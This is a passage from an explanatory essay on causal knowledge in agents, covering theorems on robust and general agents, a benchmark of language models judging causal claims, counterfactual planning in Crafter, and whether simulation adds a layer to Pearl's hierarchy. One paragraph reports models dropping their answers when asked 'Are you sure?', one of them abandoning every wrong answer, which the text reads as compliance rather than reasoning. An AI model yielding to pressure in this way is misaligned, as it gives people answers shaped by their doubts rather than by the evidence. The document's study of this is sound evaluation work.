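These experiments show that training can produce causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs such knowledge if it has to cope with enough changes in its environment. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to assess these patients well without a period of trial and error.

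The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its payoff but not the environment, as when someone bets on the weather.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- The agent decides well after any "local" intervention on any variable in the environment, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.

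Suppose we know the payoffs and can see what the agent would decide after each of these changes. If its decisions are always optimal, we can reconstruct, for almost all such tasks, the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If its expected payoff falls short of the optimum by up to δ, we can reconstruct an approximate model. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links.

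The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a pavement is wet and wins a point if it is right. The pavement is wet 80% of the time when someone turns the sprinkler on, and we want to work out this figure from the agent's bets. We tell the agent that someone will turn the sprinkler on with probability q and will otherwise dry the pavement. The probability that the pavement is wet is then 0.8q, so the agent bets on "wet" only if 0.8q is above 0.5, which means q is above 0.625. If we vary q and see the bet change at 0.625, we can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

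We then do the same with the sprinkler off. If the pavement is wet 30% of the time, the agent bets on "dry", so we mix in an intervention that wets the pavement. The bet now changes at q = 0.714, and we can recover the 30% from that value. The two percentages differ, so the sprinkler affects the pavement. Richens and Everitt's full proof applies this method to one variable after another.

The result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the agent's decisions after interventions are already Layer 2 information. Surprisingly, this small part of Layer 2 determines the rest. The result doesn't explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge, but it shows that no training method can make an agent robust to all these changes if the training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal structure. For example, a system that diagnoses a disease from a symptom may need to know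 that the disease causes the symptom, and records of the two together don't generally show this.

The third assumption is very demanding, because no real agent copes with every local intervention on every variable. An agent that copes with fewer may have only part of the causal model. The first assumption excludes most agents that act on their surroundings, although *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. "Has learned a causal model" means here that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, though the agent may not store anything like a diagram.

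### What an agent needs to pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that stays in one environment but has to achieve many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the complete state, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

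Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of each transition, meaning each next state after each action in each state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes and closes again each time. The agent presses a red or a blue button and then pushes the door 50 times. To succeed, it needs the door to open at most k times if it pressed red, or more than k times if it pressed blue. The median number of openings is 15, so the best choice is blue for k up to 14 and red from 15 upwards. We can read the door's probability of opening, 15/50, from the value of k at which the agent switches buttons, without seeing it push the door.

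Fifty pushes count as 101 subgoals. If δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error for this door to 6.8 percentage points. For an agent with only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success (δ = 0.9), the limit rises to 20.5 points, but it falls to 6.5 points if the goals are ten times as long. An agent that is even moderately successful at very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. To open a door with a single push, it only has to know which door is most likely to open, not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing precise about these probabilities, even if the choices are always optimal.

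They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from records of random actions, and each failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The models that the method recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These agents' knowledge came from the random actions, which were a large set of small trials.

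The 2025 theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose the state includes a room's temperature and a thermometer reading. An agent that heats and cools the room has to predict how both will change, but it doesn't need to know that the temperature causes the reading unless someone might warm the thermometer by hand. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may have their own version of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

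Neither theorem extends to Layer 3. As Oberst and Sontag's example showed, different mechanisms can have the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, so an agent could achieve every goal without knowing what would have happened last time if it had acted differently. The 2025 proof also covers only fully observed environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that are not told which task or environment they are in. Such an agent has to infer this from experience, so its memory must contain the information that can be recovered, under the earlier theorems, from its responses to different instructions.

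### Language models on causal questions

A language model can answer a causal question by repeating what it has read or by working out the answer. If someone asks whether smoking causes cancer, it can repeat the answer found in thousands of texts. If someone gives it the hospital records for an invented drug and asks how many patients would survive compulsory treatment, it has no published answer to repeat. It has to recognise that it should adjust for blood pressure, then calculate the answer, 25%. Good results on the first kind of question are weak evidence that a model can answer the second, and Chang complains that earlier benchmarks mostly tested the first.

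CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 answered 64% of its causal questions correctly, and Chang reports that the failures were concentrated in Layers 2 and 3.

Chang's own test, from February 2026, uses 1,360 short scenarios from medicine, economics, history, sport and daily life. In each one, a correlation suggests that one thing caused another, but the conclusion doesn't follow because of a confounder or some other bias. The model has to say whether the causal claim is valid. Chang tested six models and gives these error rates for the five commercial ones:

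| Model | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% |

More recent models generally did better, though all the models tested are now old. The test has a serious weakness because the correct answer is always "no". A program that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score, so some of the differences between models may reflect how readily each model rejects claims. The test measures whether a model can identify a bad argument, which is useful but doesn't require calculating anything, including the effect of an intervention.

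Some of the errors are also debatable. All six models were marked wrong on the same six scenarios, and Chang marks three of these as having doubtful answers. The models' answer to another of the six, about hyperinflation in Weimar Germany, is also hard to call a plain mistake. Every model accurately described how the government had financed its deficits by creating money, but the official answer is "no" because the history was written about a government that survived.

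History accounted for 33 of the 42 scenarios that at least four models got wrong. Chang suggests this is partly because historical writing is full of confident claims that one event caused another. If so, the models learned from their sources to assert causes too confidently, as Pearl's remark about doctors' interpretations would lead us to expect.

Chang also tried to correct the models' errors. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 24.5% of its wrong answers. When told which bias it had overlooked, it changed 77.6%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 31.4% and 90.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed all its wrong answers when asked only whether it was sure, which looks more like compliance than reasoning. Changes made after the more specific feedback may not show reasoning either, since naming the overlooked bias practically gives away the answer. In the Weimar case, all six models gave in.

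Chang argues that the errors occur because training on text gives a model no signal to distinguish P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)), so the model can't reliably calculate the effects of interventions in causal structures that the text doesn't explicitly describe. The claim about the missing signal is too strong, because reports of experiments provide one, as they did for Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network. The claim about calculating effects is more plausible where the text contains neither a relevant experiment nor enough information about the mechanism, but in that case a statistician with the same text couldn't calculate the effect either.

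### Counterfactual planning in Crafter

A language model that can't predict the effect of an action may still be able to use a simulator that can. Fu, Ding and colleagues tried this in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions* (AAAI 2026), using Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player sees only a small part of the map and has 22 tasks, such as collecting iron, making tools and defeating enemies.

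Before each action, the agent uses a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the things in view that matter for the task and draw a graph of which affects which. For instance, a skeleton affects the player's health. The agent adds this graph to the description of the situation, and the model proposes an action.

The agent then compares the proposed action with three alternatives: doing nothing, doing the opposite, and doing something at random. It runs each alternative in a copy of the game and calculates

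score = the average of σ(r − r') over the alternatives.

Here r is the reward for the proposed action, r' is the reward for an alternative, and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the score is 0.5 or less, the model receives the results and chooses again. If all the actions earn the same reward, the score is exactly 0.5, so the model chooses again even though the results don't favor any action. This could happen often in tasks that reward the player only after a long series of steps.

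The overall result is a kind of average of the success rates on the 22 tasks, which favours agents that can do a bit of everything over those that excel at a few.

| Method | After 1 million steps | After 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual planning | 20.4% | 36.1% |
| Language model with fixed causal knowledge (Causal-aware LLMs) | 18.9% | 33.6% |
| Language model that adapts to feedback (AdaRefiner) | 15.8% | 28.2% |
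| Achievement Distillation | 21.8% | – |
| Curious Replay | 19.4% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 14.8% | – |

Counterfactual planning beat the other two language-model methods at both stages, but Achievement Distillation, which uses the structure of the game's tasks, did slightly better after a million steps. SPRING, another language-model agent, reached 27.3% without training in the game, and human experts reached 50.5%.

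Both parts of the method contributed. After a million steps, the full method scored 20.4%, compared with 16.4% without the causal graphs, 17.8% without the comparison of actions, and 15.6% without either.

Despite its name, the comparison answers a Layer 2 question, because the agent considers what each action would do before taking any of them. The answers also come from a copy of the real game, not from anything the language model has learned. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can benefit from the results of simulated interventions, but not that it can produce them. The causal graphs come from the language model, so their contribution is some evidence that causal facts learned from text help an agent plan, although a list of the relevant objects might have helped as well.

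## Whether simulated intervention extends the hierarchy

Simulation would add a layer to Pearl's hierarchy if it could answer a kind of question that the existing three layers don't cover. A weaker claim is that simulation lets agents answer questions within the hierarchy that they couldn't otherwise answer. The two claims are easy to confuse because an agent that becomes able to answer a counterfactual question seems to have moved up a layer.

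### Acting and simulating side by side

| | Acting in the world | Running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer comes from | The environment's own mechanisms | The model's equations, and the data or knowledge behind them |
| What can make it wrong | Too few trials, an unrecorded influence on the choice of action, side effects of the action | Wrong equations, errors that add up over long runs, a planner that picks the plan the model overrates |
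| What more runs do | Reduce random error about the world | Reduce random error about the model |
| What it costs | Time, money, harm to others, sometimes irreversible damage | Computing time, plus the cost of building the model |
| Which questions it can reach | Layer 2, and those on Layer 3 for which each mechanism runs only once per case | All three layers if the model is a full SCM, but only as facts about the model |

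The last row explains much of simulation's appeal. No experiment could answer the relatives' question about the untreated patients who died, but a program can simulate the same patient with and without treatment.

The drawback is that nothing corrects the program if it is wrong. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Moruzzi gives the example of Bob, who loses weight after taking up basketball and wonders whether he would have lost it anyway. Counterfactual reasoning spares Bob from living through every alternative, but he can't go back and skip the basketball, so he never gets feedback on his answer.

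### Twenty simulated patients and twenty real ones

The inert and helpful models from earlier show what each method contributes. Both predict the same hospital records, but under compulsory treatment the inert model predicts that half of the patients would survive, while the helpful model predicts three quarters. Suppose an agent knows that one of these models is right and assigns them odds of 1 to 1.

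The agent runs the helpful model a million times with do(X = 1), and about 750,000 simulated patients live. It does the same with the inert model, and about 500,000 live. The odds are still 1 to 1, because a result is evidence for the helpful model only if it is more likely when that model is right about the hospital than when it is wrong. These results depend only on the equations and the computer's random numbers, which are the same whether the model is right or wrong.

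The agent then treats 20 real patients, chosen at random, and 15 of them live. Each survival has probability 3/4 under the helpful model and 1/2 under the inert one, so it multiplies the odds for the helpful model by 1.5. Each death multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Together, the 20 results multiply the odds by

1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7,

which raises the probability of the helpful model from 50% to 93%. If only ten patients had lived, the odds would have moved to almost 18 to 1 in favour of the inert model.

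An agent can mislead itself if it treats simulated patients as real ones. If it ran the helpful model 20 times, saw 15 simulated patients live and added the results to the hospital's file, it would become 93% sure of that model without having learned anything about the hospital. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar self-delusion.

Simulation is still useful in this example. It can supply the 3/4 and the 1/2, which the agent needs to tell which model the 15 survivors favour. The agent can also use it to choose which trial to run before involving any patients. In both models, half of the patients live under do(X = 0), so each result would multiply the odds by 1, and a trial of 20 untreated patients couldn't distinguish the models.

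Sometimes simulation alone is enough for the agent to decide. Treatment raises survival from 50% to 75% in the helpful model and makes no difference in the inert one. If treatment has no drawbacks, the agent should treat everyone without waiting for a trial.

That reasoning fails if neither model is right. In a third SCM that fits the same records, everyone who went untreated would have died if treated, and only 25% of the population would survive compulsory treatment. The agent can't discover this by simulating the other two models. In a real trial, however, it might see only five of 20 patients survive. The probability of so few survivors is about 2% under the inert model and far lower under the helpful one, so the agent would have reason to doubt both.

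### The proposal called simulated experience

In *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, Yu and Inamura (2026) explicitly claim that simulation extends Pearl's framework. They propose robots that keep revising their own causal models, partly by learning from "simulated experience", which they describe as an "epistemic extension of the SCM". Each entry in this experience records a state, the action taken, the state that followed, an alternative action, and the state the model predicts would have followed instead. The model predicts this last state using Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

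Simulated experience has three dimensions:

- *Counterfactual exploration* compares different actions under the same inferred disturbance.
- *Interventional simulation* works out what follows from setting a variable.
- *Mechanism-level abstraction* looks for mechanisms that stay the same across situations.

Counterfactual exploration belongs to Layer 3 and interventional simulation to Layer 2. Mechanism-level abstraction is a way of learning a model, so it doesn't add a new kind of question either. Yu and Inamura also assess simulations by their fidelity, their "counterfactuality" and how freely the agent can choose interventions. They express counterfactuality as P(s' | s, do(a')), the distribution of the next state s' if the agent takes action a' in state s. This is a Layer 2 quantity, because it doesn't refer to what actually happened.

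The more original part of the proposal is how the robot learns from its simulations. After each event, it calculates a discrepancy,

δ = d(s', ŝ') + λ · d(û, û'),

where d measures distance and λ is a weight. The first term compares the actual next state s' with the model's reconstruction of it, ŝ'. For the second term, the robot infers the disturbance twice, once from the real outcome (û) and once from its own counterfactual prediction (û'), and compares the two. It then adjusts the model to make δ smaller.

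But δ has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' round-trip test. A consistently wrong model, such as the one that reverses the current's effect on the boat, has a δ of zero, so the robot can't use δ to correct it.

Yu and Inamura's proposal is conceptual and reports no experiments. They would measure counterfactual accuracy by comparing the robot's predictions with parallel runs of a separate simulator, so their test relies on information from outside the robot's model. At any moment, that model is an ordinary SCM with the three layers of Pearl's hierarchy. The proposal therefore adds to the ways an agent can revise its SCM without extending what an SCM can express.

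### Using knowledge the agent already has

The weaker claim for simulation has better support. In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo discuss a puzzle about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one thin, filled with water to the same level. When people are asked which glass would spill first if both were tilted at the same rate, they often answer incorrectly. But if they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses and turn their hands until the water would spill, they often get the right answer, the wide glass.

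Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that this kind of simulation is neither observation nor inference. It differs from observation because it reveals what the person's internal model predicts. A golfer whose model is biased to the left will imagine the ball landing too far to the left, and can discover the bias only by comparing imagined swings with real ones. It differs from inference because people who imagine tilting the glasses can't identify the premises behind their answer or explain why it should be trusted. They can learn more by repeating the simulation with fuller glasses or glasses of different widths.

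On this account, the motor system already contains information about width and pouring angle, but in a form that people can't put into words. Simulation produces a result that they can state and use in further reasoning. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this "representational extraction".

They also describe a physics case from the philosopher Eran Tal. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the Bose-Hubbard model, a theory of particles in a lattice, but one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. Physicists then ran a computer simulation to find out what measurements the theory predicts, and found that the Zurich results were the kind it predicts. Without making any new measurements, they learned that the existing ones supported the theory. In the hospital example, this would be like having the results for the 20 patients before knowing that the helpful model predicts 75% survival.

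A perfect reasoner would have seen this without a simulation. Aronowitz and Lombrozo accept this, and argue that simulation is indispensable only for thinkers who can't freely experiment and can't fully inspect their own representations. Many artificial agents meet both conditions. For example, LeWM stores what it has learned about pushing blocks in the connections of a neural network, and its planner can use this knowledge only by running the network. Pearl's layers don't describe this benefit of simulation, because they classify questions by the information needed to answer them, not by how much of that information an agent has used.

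Simulation can also help an agent improve its model. In Hallucinated Replay (Talvitie, 2014), a model also trains on the wrong states it has predicted. It learns to predict what really happened next from those states, which helps it recover from its own errors in longer runs. However, the corrections come from real observations.

Mental simulation is most valuable when acting is dangerous or expensive. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows that fire is hot and painful, and that a stove works by getting hot. This person knows that touching the stove would hurt without having to try it. The knowledge still comes partly from earlier experience, and the prediction would be wrong for a stove that isn't like the fire in the relevant way, such as an induction hob that has had no pan on it.

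Lange and Kording emphasise acting where experiments are easy to run. If a light comes on whenever a switch moves, someone else may be controlling both. A person who flips the switch at a time they choose and sees the light come on can largely rule this out.

### Evidence that people simulate counterfactuals

People also seem to use simulation to decide what caused an event. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews experiments on this idea. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. According to Gerstenberg's counterfactual simulation model, people judge whether A caused this by imagining the scene without A and working out where B would have gone. The computer version removes A from a physics simulation and adds small random changes to B's motion to represent people's uncertainty about its path. If B misses the gate in three out of four runs,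 the model assigns a 75% probability that A was the cause.

In one experiment, participants watched 18 animated collisions between two objects, A and B. One group rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that A had caused B to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. Another group rated whether the outcome would have been different without A. Across the 18 clips, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

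The collisions themselves could explain that correlation, so the experiment included pairs of clips with identical collisions but different counterfactual outcomes. In both clips of one pair, A collided with B, and B didn't go through the gate. Without A, something else would have blocked B in the first clip, but B would have gone through in the second. Participants judged that A had prevented B from going through in the second clip but not in the first. A theory based only on the forces in the collision can't explain this difference.

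Another experiment tracked participants' eye movements before the balls collided. When participants had to answer a causal or counterfactual question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they only had to judge where a ball actually went.

The model doesn't explain every judgement. If A knocks a ball through the gate just before B would have, the ball would have gone through even without A, yet participants are certain that A was the cause. Gerstenberg partly accounts for this by also considering whether a slight change to A would have changed exactly how the ball went through, but the model's prediction is still too low.

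All of these are ordinary Layer 3 questions. The experiments are good evidence that people use simulation to answer such questions, but they don't reveal a kind of question that Pearl's hierarchy leaves out.

Research on children suggests a useful test for artificial agents. A child can answer a "what would have happened" question correctly just by making an ordinary prediction, so Gerstenberg recommends questions for which prediction and counterfactual reasoning give different answers. The earlier question about the boat is one.

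### Why simulation isn't a fourth layer

A fourth layer would need questions to which two structural causal models could give different answers even if all their Layer 3 probabilities were the same. Pearl and Mackenzie already call the third rung "imagining", but the name alone doesn't establish that simulated intervention belongs there.

Nested counterfactuals, which contain one "what if" inside another, might seem to qualify. Suppose a drug affects survival partly by raising the level of a hormone. How many people would survive if everyone took the drug but each person's hormone stayed at the level it would have had without the drug? Write H_0 for the hormone level without the drug, and Y_{1,h} for survival with the drug when the hormone is held at level h. Then the answer is

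the sum over h of P(Y_{1,h} = 1, H_0 = h).

Each term is a Layer 3 probability because it is the share of people who meet two conditions, each in its own version of the model. Suppose half of the population has a high hormone level without the drug, and the drug raises the level in everyone else. Everyone with a high level survives. People with a low level die without the drug, but if they took it and their level stayed low, it would still save half of them by another route. Half of the population therefore survives without the drug, and everyone survives with it. If the drug left hormone levels unchanged, the half with high levels would survive, along with half of the others, for a total of 75%.

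Deeper nesting works the same way. One replaces the innermost counterfactual variable with each value it could take, adds up the results, and works outwards. The answer is always a sum of Layer 3 probabilities, so two SCMs that agree on all of Layer 3 also agree on every nested counterfactual.

Questions about the simulation itself don't require a new layer either. One example is whether the agent would have treated a patient if its simulation had predicted 40% survival instead of 75%. This is an ordinary counterfactual once the SCM includes the simulation's result as a variable that affects the agent's decision.

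The results of a simulation are already Layer 2 or Layer 3 facts about the model. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that scientists who know a system's mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can find any causal information they want by simulating those mechanisms. Running a simulator is also a real intervention, but on a computer. An agent that sets X to 1 in a program and observes the output learns what the program does, but it needs a further argument to apply the result to patients.

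### Programs that can detect an intervention

The best formal argument that simulation is different comes from the logic of programs. As the example of Bea and Cam showed, programs can break Composition, a rule that SCMs without loops obey. Under this rule, if setting A makes B and C true, then setting B as well leaves C true.

A construction in Ibeling and Icard's proof shows how far programs can depart from SCMs. A program can test whether an intervention is holding a variable fixed by trying to change the variable and checking whether its value changed. If it did, the program restores the original value and continues. The program can therefore contain separate instructions for every combination of fixed variables, so its answer to "what if A?" need not be related to its answer to "what if A and B?"

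Very few general principles hold given this freedom. Whatever someone fixes as true during a run is still true at the end, and ordinary logic applies to the results. We can infer little from even these principles about a program that never finishes. Ibeling and Icard count "if A, then B" as true when B holds at the end of every finished run in which A is fixed as true. If no such run finishes, "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are both true.

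An agent can take fewer shortcuts when it simulates interventions with a program whose internal steps are unknown than when it uses an SCM. If setting A in an SCM makes B and C true, the agent can infer that C will still be true when it sets both A and B. With the program, it has to simulate setting both to check.

But the difference doesn't create a higher layer. The questions are still about what happens if someone sets certain variables, though a wider class of systems can answer them. An SCM can also represent these programs if it has enough variables, such as one for Bea's position at each moment. To represent a program that detects interventions, the SCM needs a variable that records whether someone is holding X fixed.

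Real systems can behave like such programs. If patients skip doses only when the drug is compulsory, its effect depends on who decided they should take it, and an SCM that includes only the treatment does not represent this.

### Carrying a simulated result into the world

*From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) discusses simulated online communities in which language models play the members, so a platform can test a rule before adopting it. Such a simulation may produce believable conversations without correctly predicting what the rule would do. The paper calls the results of simulations "simulator-conditional causal estimates".

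In their invented example, researchers run 1,000 discussions with and without a bot that responds to the first uncivil message. Severe harassment develops in 30% of discussions without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never provokes harassment, 80 discussions develop severe harassment either way, 220 do so only without the bot, and 700 never do.

These figures are useful for different questions. A moderator looking at a discussion that turned abusive without the bot may ask whether the bot would have prevented the abuse. The probability that it would have is 220/300, or 73%. A designer may ask what share of the discussions that stayed civil with the bot would have turned abusive without it. The answer is 220/920, or 24%.

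If the bot sometimes provokes harassment, perhaps because people find it patronising, these figures are minimums. Given the two overall rates, the answer to the moderator's question could then be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and the answer to the designer's anywhere from 24% to 33%.

Goyal and colleagues consider a simulator adequate if its rates are close to the real ones for the interventions and outcomes of interest. They see it as an advantage that researchers decide which simulated discussions get the bot, because no hidden factor can then influence both the bot's presence and the outcome. But this control doesn't remove confounding that the model learned from its training data. For example, if the model was trained on the physicians' records without blood pressure, a perfectly randomised trial inside it would still show 74.1% survival with the drug, when the true rate is 25%.

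A platform can test a simulator against real rates only if it already knows how often harassment develops with and without the bot, and then it doesn't need the simulator to estimate the average effect. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest starting with interventions that researchers have already studied, such as bans and explanations for removed posts. Even if the simulator gets the exact figures wrong, it may correctly rank the interventions by effect size.

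This is a sensible test, but passing it is only indirect evidence about the bot. A simulator might correctly predict the effects of bans but not how people respond to a machine that tells them to be polite. The language models' training data may also include the published studies, in which case the models could reproduce those results without being able to predict new ones. A small trial of the bot with real people would be better evidence.

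Layer 3 estimates need further support. A simulator could match both real rates exactly and still be wrong about the moderator's 73%, just as the inert and reversing models agree on every trial but disagree about individual patients. The platform can't run a real discussion twice to check, so it would need good reason to believe that the bot never provokes harassment, or detailed knowledge of how people respond to it.

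An agent with several simulators can combine their predictions, giving more weight to those that did better in real trials. Before the hospital trial, the agent gave the inert and helpful models equal weight, so it predicted 62.5% survival under compulsory treatment. After 15 of the 20 patients lived, it gave the helpful model a weight of 93%, and the combined prediction rose to 73%. These weights only compare the models the agent has considered, so it should also check that the best one fits the results well.
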